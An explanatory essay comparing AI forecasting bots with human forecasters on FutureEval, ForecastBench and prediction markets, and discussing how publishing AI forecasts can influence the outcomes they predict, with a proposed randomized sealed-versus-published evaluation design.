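The forecasting website Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI bots answer some of the same questions as ten of the site's professional forecasters (Pros). If the bots' combined forecast gave probability b to what happened and the Pros' gave probability p, the bots score 100 × ln(b/p). A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 50%, the bots gain 18 points if the event happens and lose 22 if it doesn't. The table shows the average score of the ten best bots in each season, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*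 (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove a tie, because that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The best individuals still have an edge: four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

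ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute extrapolated from past progress that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems probably already had. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human score. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

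People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, though the FutureEval results better support the claim that AI equals it.

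### Trading profits and accuracy scores

AI traders' profits suggest stronger forecasting than Metaculus results do. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that one founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. The same article showed that professional forecasters were still well ahead of AI on Metaculus as of May.

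The difference arises partly because the May results covered general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, without the research software that forecasting companies build around them. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that this software is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. Adding those nine months to the trend put the best systems at about 31 points in July, compared with 36 for the Pros.

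Specialised bots had almost caught up with the Pros by then. They made their forecasts for the spring tournament between January and April, but Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, did not report the results until September. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Profit also depends on more than accuracy. A person may need several hours to find a mispriced bet, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can search hundreds of markets a week, so it can make far more money than a Pro without being more accurate on a typical question. The founders also reported their profits themselves, and those whose AIs lost money had less reason to mention it. The founder who made $2 million did not expect to do so again, because the AI had already made the easiest profits and similar AIs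 were competing for the rest.

### How much influence each test allows

FutureEval gives forecasts very little chance to affect the outcomes they predict. Metaculus gives the bots 90 minutes to answer each question, hides the bots' forecasts from the Pros, and keeps the Pros' forecasts private throughout the tournament. These rules are meant to prevent copying, but they also leave the public with little to react to. Many of the outcomes would be hard for a forecast to change anyway, such as the global temperature in March or the number of vehicles Tesla delivers in a quarter.

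Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions, half from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and half from prediction markets. An AI's forecast in a research file this large probably has few readers, but the market questions have a public price that people may act on. Some researchers instead test AI on questions whose answers are already known. Those forecasts can't influence the outcomes, but the AI may have seen the answers in its training data or in a web search.

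Trading is at the other extreme, because a large trade moves a price that everyone can see.

FutureEval and ForecastBench scores therefore roughly measure baseline accuracy, and they may not carry over once people act on the forecasts. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening if nobody sees a forecast. The Pros privately say 40% and an AI says 60%. If the AI's forecast also stays private, it loses 8.1 points to the Pros on average. If the AI publishes its forecast and the pass-through is 0.6, the chance of the event rises to 52% and the AI gains 1.6 points on average. If the pass-through is −0.5, the chance falls to 30% and the AI loses 16.2 points on average.

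The AI's forecast is equally far from the baseline in all three cases. The difference between −8.1 and 1.6 is large enough that one such question in every 37 would offset the summer gap between the bots and the Pros.

### Grading an AI against a price that AI helped set

ForecastBench grades forecasts on market questions by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who does as well as the price gets zero, and a negative score means the forecaster did better than the price. Forecasters see an earlier price, from ten days before their forecasts are due.

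In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The closest were an AI system from the company Cassi, at −0.022, and the superforecasters, at −0.017.

Much of a typical AI's score comes from the market price it is given. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price.

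A comparison with the market is harder to interpret if AI traders helped set the price. Suppose people alone would set a price h, the AI's forecast is a, and AI traders pull the price a fraction w of the way towards a. The market price m is then

m = (1 − w)h + wa,

and the gap between the AI and the market is

a − m = (1 − w)(a − h).

This has the same form as the equation for house prices, with the market price in place of the sale price. In the table, the event's true chance is 30% and w is 0.8.

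| | An accurate AI | An inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Price set by people alone | 50% | 30% |
| AI's forecast | 35% | 50% |
| Price after AI trading | 38% | 46% |
| AI's expected Brier advantage over people alone | 0.0375 | −0.0400 |
| AI's expected Brier advantage over the actual price | 0.0039 | −0.0144 |

The accurate AI loses about 90% of its measured advantage because traders have already used its forecasts to correct the price. Traders have also moved the price toward the inaccurate AI's mistaken forecast, so its measured disadvantage shrinks by almost two thirds. This can happen even if an AI's owner never trades, as long as the traders' AIs make similar forecasts.

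Using the price as a stand-in for an outcome that is years away is even riskier. With w at 0.8, an AI that disagrees with human traders by 20 percentage points will seem only four points off, whether it is right or wrong. Graders should wait for the outcome where they can, and publish the ordinary Brier score beside the comparison with the market.

### Giving up a dollar because of a prediction

These problems matter only if people respond to AI forecasts. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people change a decision because they think an AI has predicted it, using an experiment based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take Boxes A and B or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were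 fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

In the first two studies, 41% to 45% of participants who heard that an AI had made the prediction took only Box B, giving up the dollar. Among those who heard that a random device had filled the box, 15% to 26% did. The AI description therefore changed the choices of roughly 15% to 30% of participants, and the others who gave up the dollar would have done so anyway. Participants who heard about the AI gave up the dollar 1.6 times as often in one study and 2.8 times as often in the other. The pooled odds ratio of 3.39 compares the odds of giving up the dollar, not how often people did so.

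Naito and Shirado estimate that participants in the AI groups earned 10.7% to 42.9% less than they would have if everyone had taken both boxes. About 43% of these participants gave up the dollar. Each of them loses a quarter of the $4 available if Box B is full, and everything if it is empty.

This is evidence that merely believing an AI prediction exists can change people's decisions when real money is at stake. No AI predicted anything in the experiment, and participants saw no prediction before choosing. The effect also occurs with human experts. In hypothetical scenarios about job interviews and similar choices, 26.7% of participants gave up the guaranteed benefit when an AI had made a prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

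In another study, participants made the choice five times and learned the result after each round. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%. This is also a moved outcome, because the AI was predicting the participants' own decisions. Naito and Shirado describe it as self-fulfilling, but ordinary learning could explain most of it. Box B was empty in every round, so people who chose it alone earned nothing and had good reason to switch. They might have switched even if nobody had mentioned a prediction.

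### When many people consult similar models

Suppose 1,000 suppliers each ask an AI whether a retailer will go bankrupt. If the AIs make unrelated mistakes, some suppliers will worry too much and others too little, and the effects will partly cancel out. If every AI wrongly estimates a 40% chance of bankruptcy, all the suppliers may demand payment in advance, which could bankrupt the retailer.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, make the same mistakes on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three work like a single forecaster with some noise.

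The correlation is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so when an unlikely event happens, nearly every forecaster has a large error in the same direction. If every event had a true chance of 50% and two forecasters made independent mistakes of about 20 percentage points, their errors measured this way would still have a correlation of 0.86. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

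Spiro also tested whether AI had changed people's beliefs, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved slightly towards those of the models. But the community was also moving towards the right answer, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' apparent effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its second reading came from early February 2023, before any of the three models existed. The study therefore doesn't show that beliefs changed, but it can't rule that out. It didn't examine decisions or outcomes.

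### Market prices that people coordinate around

A public price can have more influence than the same forecast given privately. A donor who quietly doubts a candidate may keep giving money, but a market price of 20% shows that other people have doubts too. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that such a price can become a focal point, a conspicuous value around which people coordinate. He models the outcome O as a function of the price p and other causes, and asks whether the slope ∂O/∂p differs from zero. If the outcome is a probability, this slope is the pass-through.

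Nechepurenko expects a price change to have the most influence when it lasts, many traders contribute to it and those traders mostly agree. During the 2024 American presidential race, Donald Trump's price on the betting site Polymarket rose by 11 percentage points after the June debate, but only two of those points remained four hours later. It rose by 11 points again after the assassination attempt in July and stayed there. An index combining these three conditions is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt. These figures are rough because Nechepurenko had no direct data on how concentrated the trading was.

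The paper shows that prices moved, but it doesn't estimate the slope, so it doesn't show that the prices changed anyone's beliefs or decisions, or the outcome. For instance, in the day after the debate, the market's probability that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to 50%, and he did withdraw in July. But party leaders and donors had watched the debate themselves and may have reacted to that instead of the price. Nechepurenko also cites research which found that the most visible prediction market of 2024, which presumably had the most opportunity to influence people, was the least accurate.

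### An evaluation of one public forecaster

Organisations already publish AI forecasts that people might react to. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents political forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges that AI forecasting raises for society.

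To measure this influence, a company needs many comparable questions. Suppose its AI forecasts whether crowdfunding projects will reach their targets. Backers may prefer projects that look likely to succeed, which would make the forecasts self-fulfilling. There are thousands of projects, and each has a clear result within weeks. The evaluation could work as follows:

1. Before a project opens, the AI forecasts its chance of success if nobody sees the forecast. The company records this with the time and posts a digital fingerprint of the record, which will reveal any later change. The record should include some random text. Otherwise, anyone could work out the forecast by calculating the fingerprint of every percentage from 0 to 100.
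2. The company sorts the projects by how much influence it expects, for example by the number of people who usually visit similar pages.
3. A lottery within each group decides whether to publish the forecast or keep it sealed. Because the lottery comes after the forecast, the company can't quietly hold back the forecasts it trusts least.
4. When the project ends, the company opens the record and reports the results for sealed and published forecasts separately.

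Here are possible results for 4,000 projects, half with a forecast of 30% and half with a forecast of 70%.

| | Sealed forecasts | Published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among projects given 30% | 400 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 |
| Successes among projects given 70% | 600 of 1,000 | 650 of 1,000 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The published forecasts have a better Brier score and better calibration, although they came from the same AI. The sealed forecasts score no better than answering 50% for every project. For the projects given 70%, publication moved the success rate from 60% to 65%, which is half of the distance to the forecast. The pass-through is therefore

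(65 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 0.5.

The 95% confidence interval from both groups of projects runs from about 0.26 to 0.74. A company that reported only the score of 0.23 would hide both the AI's weak baseline accuracy and its influence.

Backers seem to be responding to the forecasts themselves, because the success rate rises in one row of the table and falls by the same amount in the other. If publication helped projects just by drawing attention to them, the rate would rise in both rows.

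The calculation fails if the sealed forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the denominator is then zero. The company could instead randomly choose between the forecasts of two versions of its AI and compare the results, much as a property website could randomly raise or lower its estimates.

An average pass-through can still be misleading. If the pass-through is 0.1 for projects with few visitors and 0.9 for those on the front page, an average of 0.5 describes neither group. A company that forecasts many subjects should likewise separate questions its forecasts can't affect, such as the weather, from those they might, such as bank failures. It should sort the questions before it knows the answers, so that it can't assign poor results to whichever group makes it look better.

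The company could also ask its AI to forecast what will happen if the first forecast is published, and grade this second forecast only for projects whose first forecast was published. AI may be worse at conditional forecasts like this one. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

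Sealing a forecast doesn't remove every influence. Backers have limited money, so a published forecast of 70% for one project may draw funds away from a sealed one. The lottery might therefore have to select whole categories of projects, as with neighbourhoods of houses. Backers can also ask a different AI and get a similar answer. When Astral Codex Ten asked two companies' AIs how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040, they gave 7% and 8.8%, and the first answer took five minutes and cost $8. If most backers do this, the sealed and published projects will have similar results and the measured pass-through will be close to zero, even if AI forecasts have a large combined influence.

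The company must also not sell the sealed forecasts or trade on them. If it rewards its developers for accuracy, it should use only the sealed scores, so that they gain nothing from influencing the outcomes. Backers shouldn't know which projects have a sealed forecast, because Naito and Shirado found that people may respond to a prediction they can't see.

### Single events such as a national election

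This design can't measure a forecast's influence on a national election, because the election happens once and the company either publishes its forecast or doesn't. If it publishes a 70% chance for a candidate who then wins narrowly, nobody can rerun the election with the forecast sealed.

Sealing the forecast would stop it from influencing voters, but they would still see polls, market prices and forecasts from other AIs. The election result would also be weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, because a win is only 1.4 times as likely if the true chance was 70% as if it was 50%.

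A pass-through estimated from crowdfunding, or even from local elections, may not apply to a national election, because national voters have far more information than most crowdfunding backers and different reasons for acting on a forecast.

Researchers could show a forecast to randomly chosen voters and ask whether they still plan to vote. This would measure beliefs and intentions, but not the election result. They could also publish local forecasts in randomly chosen districts and compare turnout, which would measure actual decisions. But national news reaches every district, so the comparison would miss the effect of a forecast that everyone sees.

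Computer games do allow reruns. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can predict the effects of a single change. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again. They could also replay a game many times with and without a forecast on the players' screens to measure how the forecast affects a particular outcome. The result would apply only to those players in that game, since voters might follow a forecast much more or less closely.

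For an election, the company can publish a time-stamped forecast along with its record on sealed questions about other events. It should report the pass-through as unknown, even if the forecast turns out to be right.
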